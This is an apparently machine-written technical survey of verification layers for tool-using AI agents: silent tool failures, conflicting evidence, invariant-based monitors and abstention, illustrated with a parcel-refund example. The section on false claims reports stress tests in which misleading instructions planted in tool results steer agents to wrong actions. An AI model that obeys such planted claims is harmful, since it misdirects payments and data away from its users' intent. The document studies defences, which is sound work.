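# Verification layers and abstention for AI agents whose tools disagree

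## What a verification layer adds to a tool-using agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are programs that can search a database, read a web page, send a message or move money. The model observes the world only through tool results, meaning whatever a tool returns after a call. Those results can be wrong or contradict each other without any error message. An agent that reasons well from a wrong result still does the wrong thing. A verification layer is a set of components outside the agent's own reasoning that inspect its evidence, actions or answers and can change what happens next. These components may be a few lines of ordinary code, other language models, or programs that carry a mathematical proof. Before relying on one, an engineer needs to know how much it catches and how much its mistakes differ from the agent's.

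### The agent loop

Anthropic documents the loop for developers who build on its Claude models. The model receives a person's goal, the operator's instructions and a list of available tools, and outputs either text or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. The program code around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and outputs its next request. When it outputs text and no tool call, the loop stops, and that text is the final answer. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixes a file's failing tests in four turns. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports that all three pass. The agent bases that report on the test runner's output, so if the output is wrong, the report is wrong too.

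In a constructed example, a customer tells a shop's customer-service agent that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. The shop owes a refund only if the carrier has not delivered the parcel. The agent has one tool that reads the order's status in the shop's database, one that reads the carrier's tracking status, and one that issues refunds. Both status calls succeed, but the database returns "delivered" and the carrier's tool returns "in transit".

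The agent's decision may depend on which tool it calls first. It refuses the refund if it reads only the database and pays it if it reads only the carrier's status. In both cases the model can't detect the conflict, because it can compare the two results only after the harness has fetched both.

Two of these tools only read data, while the refund tool changes something outside the conversation. Carrying out such a change is called committing it. Another lookup can correct a wrong lookup, but after a wrong refund the money is already in someone's bank account. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, or idempotent, meaning that repeating a call changes nothing further. If the connection drops after a refund request and the agent tries again, a tool that is not idempotent may pay twice. The labels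 are only hints, and the protocol doesn't stop a server from labelling a tool that deletes files as read-only.

Tools also differ in how they fail. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, defines two kinds of explicit error, both of which the model can read. A malformed request, or a request for a tool that does not exist, produces a protocol error. A request that the tool could not fulfil, such as a flight search for a date in the past, produces an ordinary result with an error flag set to true.

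A silent failure gives the agent no warning, because the wrong result arrives in the expected format with no error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a catalogue service whose documentation misnames one search filter. The service ignores the filter it does not recognise, counts every record that meets the remaining condition, and returns that number with a success status code. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately produced silent failures by shifting a returned number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Agents noticed these much less often than timeouts or missing tools.

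*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, counts incomplete and ambiguous results as silent failures, as well as false ones, if the call looks successful and nobody discloses the limitation. For example, a tool that returns only the first page of a long list does little harm unless the agent reports that page as the whole list.

The protocol recommends that the receiving program validate structured results against a schema, which declares the fields a result must contain and their types. This catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs. It cannot settle the parcel's status, because "delivered" and "in transit" are both well-formed. If they describe the same parcel at the same moment, at least one is a silent failure, and nothing in either reply shows which.

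### How evidence can conflict

In the parcel example, two tools disagree, and the customer's message also contradicts the database. Two recent benchmarks show that neither the tool nor the user is always right in such conflicts. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes retail tasks in which the customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that does not. The record is right, and the agent must clear up the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address. While working, the agent finds a claim that this address is obsolete and that it should use another. Here the user's instruction is right, and an agent that follows the newer-looking evidence sends the report to the wrong place. An agent that always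 trusts the same side will therefore fail one of these tests.

A tool result can also contradict the model's memory, or what it learned in training. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) defines a conflict as a model giving different answers to the same question with and without tools. Memory may be out of date, since training stops at some point. But *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of such conflicts, is motivated by the opposite problem, that a tool can be stale or misconfigured, or can look up the wrong entity. Memory is of little use for the refund because no model learned in training where this parcel is. At most, general knowledge can help the model notice an odd record, such as one with a delivery date earlier than the order date.

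Records can also conflict because one is out of date. In the personal-assistant tasks of Lyu and colleagues, the data hold both an expired and a current record for the same contact, the user asks for the expired one, and the agent has to work out from the history which still applies. Timestamps can also show that an apparent contradiction may not be one. If the carrier recorded "in transit" at 9 a.m. and the shop recorded "delivered" at 3 p.m., both may have been correct at the time. A checker that ignores timestamps would flag a false conflict.

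### Where a check can sit, and what it can do

Agent software already lets developers attach checks. Anthropic's kit runs a developer's own code, called a hook, before a tool runs, after it returns and when the agent finishes. A hook that runs after the call can replace the tool's output before the model reads it. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of ready-made components from IBM, divided into much the same stages. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds checks that inspect side effects after an action has run.

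| Place of the check | What it inspects | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The returned data, before the model uses them | A second lookup at the carrier shows that "delivered" has a rival |
| Proposed action | The call and its arguments, before the harness runs it | A rule blocks the refund while the two statuses differ |
| Final answer | The text meant for the user | A comparison with the log catches "your refund is on its way" when no refund call succeeded |
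| State afterwards | The record that the action should have changed | A read of the payment ledger shows whether exactly one refund went out, and for the right amount |

A check on the action can catch an error before it does damage, but its limits depend on what it tests. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for simple rule-based checks at this point but concedes that they can establish only whether an action is valid and unambiguous, not whether it is the right thing to do. For example, a well-formed refund on the correct order passes such a check even if the customer already has the parcel.

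The need for a separate check on the state after an action is less obvious. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary software, argues that the check before the next action already catches most of the same failures. Each action depends on the previous one having had its intended effect, so a step that silently did nothing is detected one step later. This works well for a long chain of clicks, but a refund is often the last action of its task, with no next step to reveal a failure.

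The final state can be misleading because an agent that pays after reading only the carrier's status may happen to be right, which leaves the ledger correct. Sheng and colleagues therefore score agents with two tests, one on the final state and one on the log of what the agent read and did.

Once a check has run, the layer has five main responses: accept, retry, ask, abstain or roll back. Retrying helps with a passing fault, but not when the database holds the wrong status, because the same query will return the same error. Asking might mean having a member of staff phone the carrier. Abstaining means withholding the action or answer and giving the reason. If the harness has already committed the action, rolling back returns the agent and its environment to an earlier state. Rolling back can't recover money that has left the shop's account, so the shop has to compensate by taking a new action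 that offsets the first, in this case a new charge to the customer. Designers often chain several responses. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a rule-based check passes a proposed call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the check blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) requires more of a check than correct placement. A component other than the one that produced the work must give the verdict, and the harness must enforce that verdict so that the model cannot treat it as advice. Each check must cover one level of the task, such as a single step or the final answer, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Retries must be limited, and when they run out, the system must abstain and name the level that failed.

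In the pilot, a small model faced five questions that each required a chain of lookups. Without checks, it answered none of them, and every run continued until it hit a step limit or the provider cut it off. With simple rule-based checks, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. The evidence is thin because the second run of each question reproduced the first. The checked version also refused to repeat identical tool calls, and this loop control, rather than verification, may account for much of the difference.

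### Three senses of "independent"

People who build these systems often call a checker independent, but they can mean quite different things by it. In the weakest sense, the verdict comes from a different piece of code or a separate call to a model. Afoud and Wu's model-based judges were independent in this sense, but they were the same model as the agent and examined the same tool outputs. Afoud and Wu concluded that such judges share the agent's blind spots and are least reliable in exactly the cases where the agent is also least reliable, so the judges meet the researchers' first condition only nominally.

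To provide separate evidence, a checker must have observations that the agent did not use. Dip and colleagues measured the value of such observations by keeping the judge the same and varying only the information it received. Under silent faults, unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Adding a judge that had only the agent's information, and whose verdict the harness enforced, reduced this to 70.8%. When the same judge also received the results of extra queries, designed so that their counts had to add up, the figure fell to 6.1%. Those queries went to the same faulty service, so a differently worded question can sometimes provide separate evidence without a second source.

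The strongest sense concerns separate errors. Two components have independent errors, on a given kind of case, if knowing that one erred says nothing about whether the other did. In symbols, for components A and B:

P(A and B both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)

If two components are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors share a cause, that figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the second component would add nothing.

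Separate components with separate records can still fail this test. Suppose another shop copies the carrier's scans into its own database. If a driver scans the wrong parcel, both systems return "delivered", and their agreement adds no evidence that the parcel arrived. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' comparison of memory and tools, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave matching answers with and without tools on 83.6% of questions, and on 9.4% of all questions the matching answer was wrong. So roughly one agreement in nine was on a wrong answer. Shared mistakes should be expected there, since a single model produced both answers.

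### From heuristic checkers to principled critics

Checkers also differ in what supports their verdicts. They range from heuristic checkers, which are rules or prompts that catch known patterns of error but carry no stated guarantee, to principled critics, which base their verdicts on a proof from a specification, a calibrated error rate or evidence they gathered themselves. A gate, meaning a check in ordinary program logic with no model call, can be either. For example, a rule that looks for the word "error" in a reply is a heuristic, but a rule that tests an invariant, a condition that every correct result must satisfy, can prove that a result is wrong in a few lines of code.

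The Silent Error Review component of Wright and colleagues is a good example of a heuristic verification layer. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the tool's reply, and the model labels the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. The component is meant to catch replies that carry a success code but have a body such as "Service under maintenance". Adding it nearly doubled an agent's average success across sets of database queries, but that result does not measure its false-accept rate, the share of wrong results that it lets through. Given the shop's reply of "delivered", the reviewing model would see a complete answer to the question and no sign of an error.

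*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places a guardrail between an agent and its tools. The operator's policy is written in Lean 4, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. When the agent proposes a call, the guardrail takes a fresh snapshot of the operator's records. It allows the call only if some permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and none of the needed data is missing or malformed. Sankar and colleagues proved that the guardrail never allows a call that the written policy rules out.

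The proof protects the shop only if the snapshot is accurate and every consequential call passes through the guardrail. In the refund case, the snapshot may be wrong. Suppose the policy permits a refund only when the order's status is not "delivered", and the snapshot comes from the shop's database, which lists the order as delivered. The guardrail correctly applies the policy to the snapshot and denies the refund, even if the parcel is still in a van. If the snapshot used the carrier's status instead, the same proved procedure would allow the refund.

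## What agents do with wrong tool results when nothing checks them

A verification layer is worth adding only if agents miss wrong tool results without one. Researchers measure this with fault injection, in which they corrupt a tool result partway through a task and record what the agent does next. To handle the fault well, the agent has to notice it, change its plan, and recover by still reaching the right outcome. In the parcel example, it would have to doubt the database's "delivered" status, call the carrier, and then decide correctly about the refund. An agent may do only some of these things, such as noticing a fault but carrying on with its original plan, or reaching the right outcome without noticing the fault.

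*Tools Fail* (2024), by Sun, Min, Chang and Bisk, an early experiment of this kind, gave language models a broken calculator and also tested them on robot-planning tasks. The models often accepted the wrong outputs. To catch such an output, a model has to rely on indirect cues, such as the fact that the product of two large numbers can't have three digits. The researchers asked the models to accept or reject a single output, but an agent in the middle of a task gets no such request.

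### How often agents notice

Kraishan tested agents in the middle of tasks, running 1,920 trials. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools act on simulated file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts. Each trial contained at most one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silently corrupted value. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which generates reasoning text before it answers, and an "instruct" model from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. A separate language model read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a human's on 86% of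 the 92 trials that both coded.

Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and the rate hardly differed between timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. For a plausible wrong value, the rate was 58.8%. That figure overstates detection because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If false alarms are as common on wrong values as on right ones, agents caught only about 44% of the wrong values. The figure also understates detection in one way, because it excludes faults that agents noticed but did not mention.

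Shopping agents did worse in *RITE* (2026), a benchmark that injects silent errors into e-commerce tasks. They noticed the error in 20.8% to 33.6% of runs, depending on the model. The tasks and errors differ from Kraishan's, so the gap in results may have little to do with the models.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that read fluently. An agent has reason to suspect an error when a car's fuel level exceeds its tank's capacity, or when a list is shorter than it was a moment ago, but a database that wrongly returns "delivered" gives no such clue.

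### From noticing to a better plan

In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models they were paired with, on the same tasks and faults, but changed plan 10.4 points more often. Kraishan counted a change of plan whenever the agent's first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the failed one. The two groups recovered about equally often.

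The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The Claude gap did not hold up under a different statistical analysis, and the DeepSeek gap is within chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. Three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning models are worse at this in general, but these results give an operator no reason to choose the reasoning version as a safeguard against faulty tools.

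Agents can fail a task even after seeing an explicit error. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) returned a temporary error on the first tool call of each task. Accuracy fell by roughly 30% across 21 mostly small models, although a correct retry would have earned full marks.

But retrying is the wrong response to other faults. *Bench2Robust* (2026) therefore separates cases where the original route still works from those where the agent must switch to another and those where no route is left. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell such situations apart. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks whose tools misbehave in one of five ways: outdated documentation, lost arguments, crashes, changed output formats, or conflicting sources. Every task still has at least one route to the correct answer.

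The best of twelve models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. After the first failed call, models retried the same tool in 44 to 76% of cases, but a model's retry rate poorly predicted its score. Nearly half of the failed runs kept calling tools intensively without making progress.

Conflicting sources were among the harder problems. The twelve models averaged about 32% success on those tasks, compared with 58% on tasks where only the output format had changed. A majority vote would not have been reliable, because the tasks required the agent to check whether each source was complete and then resolve the contradiction.

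When an agent doubts a single value, the obvious response is to call the tool that produced it again. In *RITE*, agents that noticed an error recovered in 65.5% of the runs where they did this and 38.7% of the runs where they did not. The agents chose whether to call again, so some of that difference may reflect easier tasks or better models. In 57.8% of the runs where the agent noticed an error, its latest reading from the tool was still the corrupted one. Agents could also fail with the correct data. One reconstructed the right timestamps, then redefined the time window it was meant to search and picked the wrong comment.

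### Why recovery rates differ so much

Agents' reported recovery from silent failures ranges from nearly complete to almost none. Most of this spread probably comes from differences in whether a task's outcome depends on the corrupted value and whether later evidence can replace that value.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the simulated environment's final state with the one the same model reached without a fault. Because models vary between runs, the baseline is 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state. After a silently corrupted value, runs matched the fault-free state 60.4% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

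Corrupted values can still do harm, because an agent that reads a wrong number can leave the environment intact but give the user a wrong report, which Kraishan's measure doesn't cover. Within a given type of fault, noticing the corruption was associated with better odds of recovery, though the link weakened after Kraishan also controlled for the model. The overall recovery rates, 55.6% when the agent noticed and 55.7% when it didn't, are misleading because agents rarely notice corruption but often end in the right state anyway.

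*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports much higher recovery on a different kind of task. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, whose questions each require combining several facts. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on and let the agent continue. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5% of those judged still reached the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78%.

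Recovery was common there because every later tool call returned genuine results, so one more search could find the right evidence. The agents had also shown they could answer these questions, and some may have known the answers from training.

In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. These runs account for more than six in ten of the correct answers. An operator who looks only at final answers would not learn that a tool had failed, and the same tool might do real damage in a task with fewer chances to recheck the evidence.

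ToolMaze, a benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is much less forgiving. Its 400 tasks chain simulated tools, and the silent faults corrupt values that later tools use. Each task has one fault-free version and four faulty ones, for 2,000 test cases in all. The faulty versions cover every combination of explicit or silent and one-off or permanent faults. Retrying fixes a one-off fault, but a permanent one requires another route or, where none exists, stopping and reporting the problem. The table gives task completion rates for four of the nine models tested.

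| Model | No fault | One-off explicit error | One-off silent failure | One-off silent failure, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 3.3 | 9.5 |

The collapse in the silent column is striking because Zhu and colleagues meant the errors to be detectable by common sense. They are typically values such as a negative price, or a count of ten next to an empty list. Calling the same tool once more would have returned the correct value. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) has since used 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks to test whether adding a check on results helps.

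In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), corrupted tool outputs harmed all six models tested more than altered tool interfaces, altered requests or runtime errors did. With corrupted outputs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 56.8% and GPT-5.4-mini from 98.4% to 50.3%. However, some of these tasks may have become impossible. In a subset of 144 cases where the fault removed evidence, every model failed on the same 95.

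It is less clear whether unreliable tools hurt agents more than unreliable users do. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added either faulty tool results or confusing user messages to existing benchmarks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 normally, 0.61 with faulty tools and 0.72 with confusing users. On VitaBench, either one lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45. The faulty tool results included crashes as well as false data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of silent failures.

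### Whether a warning helps

Kraishan tried the simplest remedy, adding a line to the prompt that told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of failures noticed rose by 0.6 points in the instruct model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, and both changes could be due to chance. For silent failures alone, the share fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

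The warning in ToolMaze worked much better, as the table's last column shows, though it left every model well below its fault-free score. It was more specific, telling the model to check that fields were present, values reasonable and types correct, and it allowed the model to stop and report a step that could not be done. Permission to stop can't explain the gains in the table, where the right response was to retry. How obvious the errors are probably matters more. A model told to look for unreasonable values can find a negative price, but it may miss a number that is 20% too high because the number looks reasonable.

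Two other experiments fit this reading. In *Tools Fail*, a short disclaimer improved detection when models judged one output at a time. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to examine images, gave an agent false tool reports that an object in the image was absent. A sceptical prompt restored some, but not all, of the agent's confidence in what it had seen. The agent could compare the tool's report with the image.

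Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of their tasks. When a model failed, they told it what was wrong with the tools and let it try again. Accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering roughly 60 to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten extra rounds without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 77.5% when told about the faults and 53.5% with the extra rounds.

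They conclude that the main bottleneck is diagnosing the fault, and the comparison supports this. But nobody could give this hint in ordinary use, because it requires knowing that the agent has failed and why. The result is better read as an estimate of how much a component that reliably identified faults would help on tasks that can still be solved.

### False claims about what to do

A tool result can also contain instructions that mislead an agent. Sheng and colleagues, who devised the payment report with the supposedly obsolete address, built 55 such cases across 11 kinds of work. In each case, the agent could have consulted evidence that settled the matter. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, agents followed the false claim to the wrong outcome in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

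Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest failure rate, at 55.3%. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex failed in 88.7% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI in 85.8%. All three developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. Claude's failure rate ranged from 0% on a database-migration task to 100% on a task that required choosing the right source for a billing ledger. In the migration run that Sheng and colleagues examined, it read a downloaded helper script, recognised that running the script would overwrite the decision, and checked the current records first.

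Those rates come from a stress test whose cases Sheng and colleagues developed over five rounds, using feedback from earlier runs. They warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployed systems.

In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently to a false claim from a user and one from a tool. They added a sentence steering the model towards a wrong function to 200 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark, either in the user's message or as a policy note attached to a tool result. The eleven models, all specialised or open-weight, such as Qwen3 and Salesforce's xLAM 2, called the suggested function in 36.3% of cases when the user confidently recommended it and in 31.4% when a tool result did. Hedged wording lowered these figures to 27.7% and 22.1%. The models therefore followed notes in tool results almost as often as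 they followed users.

Under the most damaging kind of false claim, task success fell by an average of 16.9 points, and by 23.4 for Qwen3 14B. Success scores also don't capture every case of compliance. Among runs that succeeded both with and without the misleading policy note, the model still called the suggested function 14.5% of the time. These runs get full marks because the final state is right, even though the agent carried out an unnecessary operation.

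Tools' own mistakes appear to mislead agents less often than planted errors do, though there is little evidence. *ToolGate* examined 309 calls in which an image tool made a mistake of its own and the agent's answer before the call was correct. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This rate is far below those in the stress tests, but an agent that can see the image can check the tool's report against it, while the parcel agent cannot see the parcel.

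Current harnesses do little to make up for this. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of four open-source harnesses (Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenCode). All four could block a risky action, such as a shell command or a file change, but none could force the agent to corroborate a claim before acting on it. They also enforced no checks on the reliability of command outputs, logs or replies from other services.

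## Checking tool results against invariants

A harness can catch some faulty tool results by testing each result against invariants, such as "a price is above zero" or "the payment equals the sum of the items". It is hard to find invariants that faulty results often break but correct results never do.

### Where invariants come from

Software engineers have used such checks for decades. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer described in 1992, they specify what must be true when a part of a program is called and what it guarantees when it returns. A check on a tool result tests that guarantee. Engineers can write these guarantees by hand, take them from a schema, or infer them from error-free runs.

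Dip and colleagues wrote one by hand for services that count records. If N(A) is the number of records that meet condition A, then for any second condition B:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a shop has 300 orders from March, of which 90 have been delivered. A working service returns 90 for the delivered orders and 210 for the rest, which add up to 300. A service that ignores the delivery filter returns 300 both times, which add up to 600. The harness can send the extra queries itself, and nobody needs to know the true count. The rule assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it. An order with a blank status might appear in neither count and set off a false alarm.

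Schemas provide invariants with almost no extra work, but these invariants are weak. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that flagged schema violations and tool errors. The researchers corrupted agents' tool calls without breaking the required format. The monitor fired on 3.2% of the corrupted runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without corruption, so it failed to detect the corruption.

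A published list of the parameters a service accepts is more useful. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation that misnamed one filter on each of nine real research services. With no safeguard, agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. When the harness rejected any request with an unlisted parameter, wrong counts fell to 21.0% of runs, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%.

Invariant mining goes back to Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues built to infer invariants from a program's behaviour. Daikon fills a fixed set of templates, such as "x is never below c", with a program's variables, records their values during test runs, and keeps every statement that no run contradicts. *DesCert* (2022) gives the example of a program that manages a stack, where the position of the top item is never below −1, the value that marks an empty stack. The statements Daikon keeps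 are only likely to be true, because they rest on a limited number of runs. For one binary-search routine in *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), Daikon produced 62 candidates from the initial tests, and most were invalid.

Better candidate invariants reduce the number that hold only by accident. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) had a language model propose invariants from a program's source code, then tested them against runs as Daikon does. Reviewers judged 50 invariants from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them. They found that 76% of Daikon's invariants held only by accident in the test runs, compared with 18% of the language model's. A harness seldom has access to a tool's source code, so it may not gain as much from this method.

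### How Outcome Monitors works

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah mined invariants from tool results. They took fault-free runs of ToolMaze, the benchmark of chained tools on which agents rarely recovered from silent faults, and split its tasks into five groups. They checked each group only against invariants mined from the other four, so that no task's own results shaped the invariants used to check it.

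For each tool, the algorithm records which fields appear in every result and what types of value they hold. It then looks for five kinds of relation and accepts a relation only if it holds in every sample and enough samples support it. The examples in the table come from the constructed refund case.

| Invariant | Support needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Echoed field: a value in the result equals the argument the agent sent | 2 calls with their results | A lookup of order 4417 returns order 4417 |
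| Positivity: a number is above zero | 3 samples | The item's price |
| Allowed values: a text field stays within a known set | 4 samples with at most 8 distinct values, and a field name that suggests a category | The status is "shipped", "in transit" or "delivered" |
| Linear relation: one number is a fixed multiple of another, plus a constant | 4 samples with at least 3 distinct values | The price in cents is 100 times the price in dollars |
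| Date order: one date never precedes another | 2 samples, for three fixed pairs of fields | The delivery date is not before the order date |

The linear rule needs three distinct values because a straight line fits any two points. The date rule requires less evidence. If two dates came in random order, two samples would both satisfy the rule by chance a quarter of the time, although restricting it to three pairs of fields limits such accidents. Mining 400 workflows produced 15,041 invariants in under two seconds, without any model calls.

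When a tool returns a result, the harness tests it against that tool's invariants and passes it to the agent unchanged. If the result breaks an invariant, the harness adds a note that identifies the invariant and lists tools that might recover the information. The agent may ignore the note. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text instead of a whole number, and the note listed that tool and a second weather service.

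### What the notes did for agents

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the same tasks with and without the monitor. In all but the last row of this table, they planted a fault in what the agent read.

| Test | Completed without notes | Completed with notes |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, four DeepSeek and Qwen models | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| τ-bench retail, impossible order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
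| τ-bench retail, payment does not match items, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, held-out tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| ToolMaze without faults, two DeepSeek models | 74 of 114 | 74 of 114 |

Completion on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across the four models, but nearly three-quarters of the runs still failed. The benefit persisted when the DeepSeek models had a larger reasoning budget. On τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, completion rose by 14.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 12.0 points for the larger V4 Pro. Flash's entire gain came from cases with order statuses outside the permitted set. When the payment did not match the items, nine tasks succeeded only with the notes and nine only without them.

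In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the monitor flagged the fault in every held-out task but made no net difference, because the agent completed most of these tasks despite the fault. The other results fit this pattern. Notes added 15 to 28 points where agents completed at most 16% of tasks with a fault present, and no more than about 6 points where they already completed 70% or more.

These tests favour the monitor because the τ-bench and AppWorld faults were designed so that its invariants could express them. The results therefore show whether agents can use a correct alarm, but they are weak evidence of how often the monitor would raise one in ordinary use.

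False alarms carry a risk even when the agent may ignore them. The monitor issued mistaken notes in 14 of the 114 fault-free ToolMaze runs. The total number of successes was the same with and without the monitor, but five tasks that succeeded without it failed with it, offset by five others that succeeded only with it.

### The list of tools

A note contains a warning that something is wrong, a description of the problem, and a list of tools that could help. To find out which part matters, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every tool result, right or wrong, in 57 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models. Agents completed 43 of 114 runs when the warning included the list of recovery tools, 30 when it did not, and 29 with no warning, so almost all of the gain came from the list.

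The list probably helped because it gave agents information they could not easily find. None of the 270 tool descriptions named a tool's substitutes. The researchers compiled the list from ToolMaze's public files, so an operator who wanted the same benefit would have to write down which tools can replace which. In the refund case, the operator would list the carrier's tracking tool as the substitute for the shop's database.

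The other parts of the note had no measurable effect. Agents did about as well with a general caution as with a description of the broken property (43 and 40 completions out of 114). In another test, the harness attached the warning to the next result that passed instead of the suspect one, and agents completed 32 runs instead of 33. These comparisons could easily have missed a difference of less than about 18 points. Even so, much of the headline gain may come from showing agents their alternatives, with accurate detection adding less. Detection did reduce the number of warnings to between 80 and 91 per model, compared with about 600 under constant warning.

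The list also complicates the comparison with a model reviewer. The reviewer, a second call to the agent's own DeepSeek model, examined each tool call before it ran and could request up to five revisions. Across 160 runs, agents completed 29 tasks without help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the notes. At list prices, the notes added $0.13 to the total cost and the reviewer $9.24. But the reviewer inspected calls, whereas the planted faults were in the results, and the notes had the advantage of the list. The experiment therefore supports using the cheap check for this kind of fault, but doesn't show that rules beat model critics in general.

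When Dip and colleagues reran ToolMaze with seven open-weight models, the even simpler method of sending every call twice and using the second reply gave 43.7% completion under silent faults, against 30.5% for Outcome Monitors. Some of ToolMaze's faults disappear on the second call, but on the researchers' own benchmark, where faults persist, the method left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as no guard. It also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

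### How many alarms are true

A detector that catches most faults can still raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. In their audit of the harder ToolMaze tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. Suppose 2% of an operator's tool results are faulty. Out of 10,000 results, 200 are faulty and the monitor flags 159 of them. It also flags 136 of the 9,800 correct ones. So 159 of 295 alarms, or 54%, are true. In general, if p is the share of results that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

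share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

An earlier version of the monitor, which checked only the schema, caught 55% of faults and wrongly flagged 18% of correct results. With the same 2% fault rate, it would raise 110 true alarms and 1,764 false ones per 10,000 results, so only 6% of its alarms would be true. The mined version would do no better if one result in a thousand were faulty, because about 5% of its alarms would then be true.

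The monitor's false-accept rate is 20.4%, so in the 2% example it passes 41 of the 200 faulty results. About 0.4% of the results that pass are wrong, which is a useful improvement on 2%, but an operator who treats a pass as proof will sometimes act on bad data.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. If they are independent, an agent that reads ten correct results has a 13% chance of seeing at least one. The fault-free control had a similar rate, with a mistaken note in 14 of 114 runs (12%).

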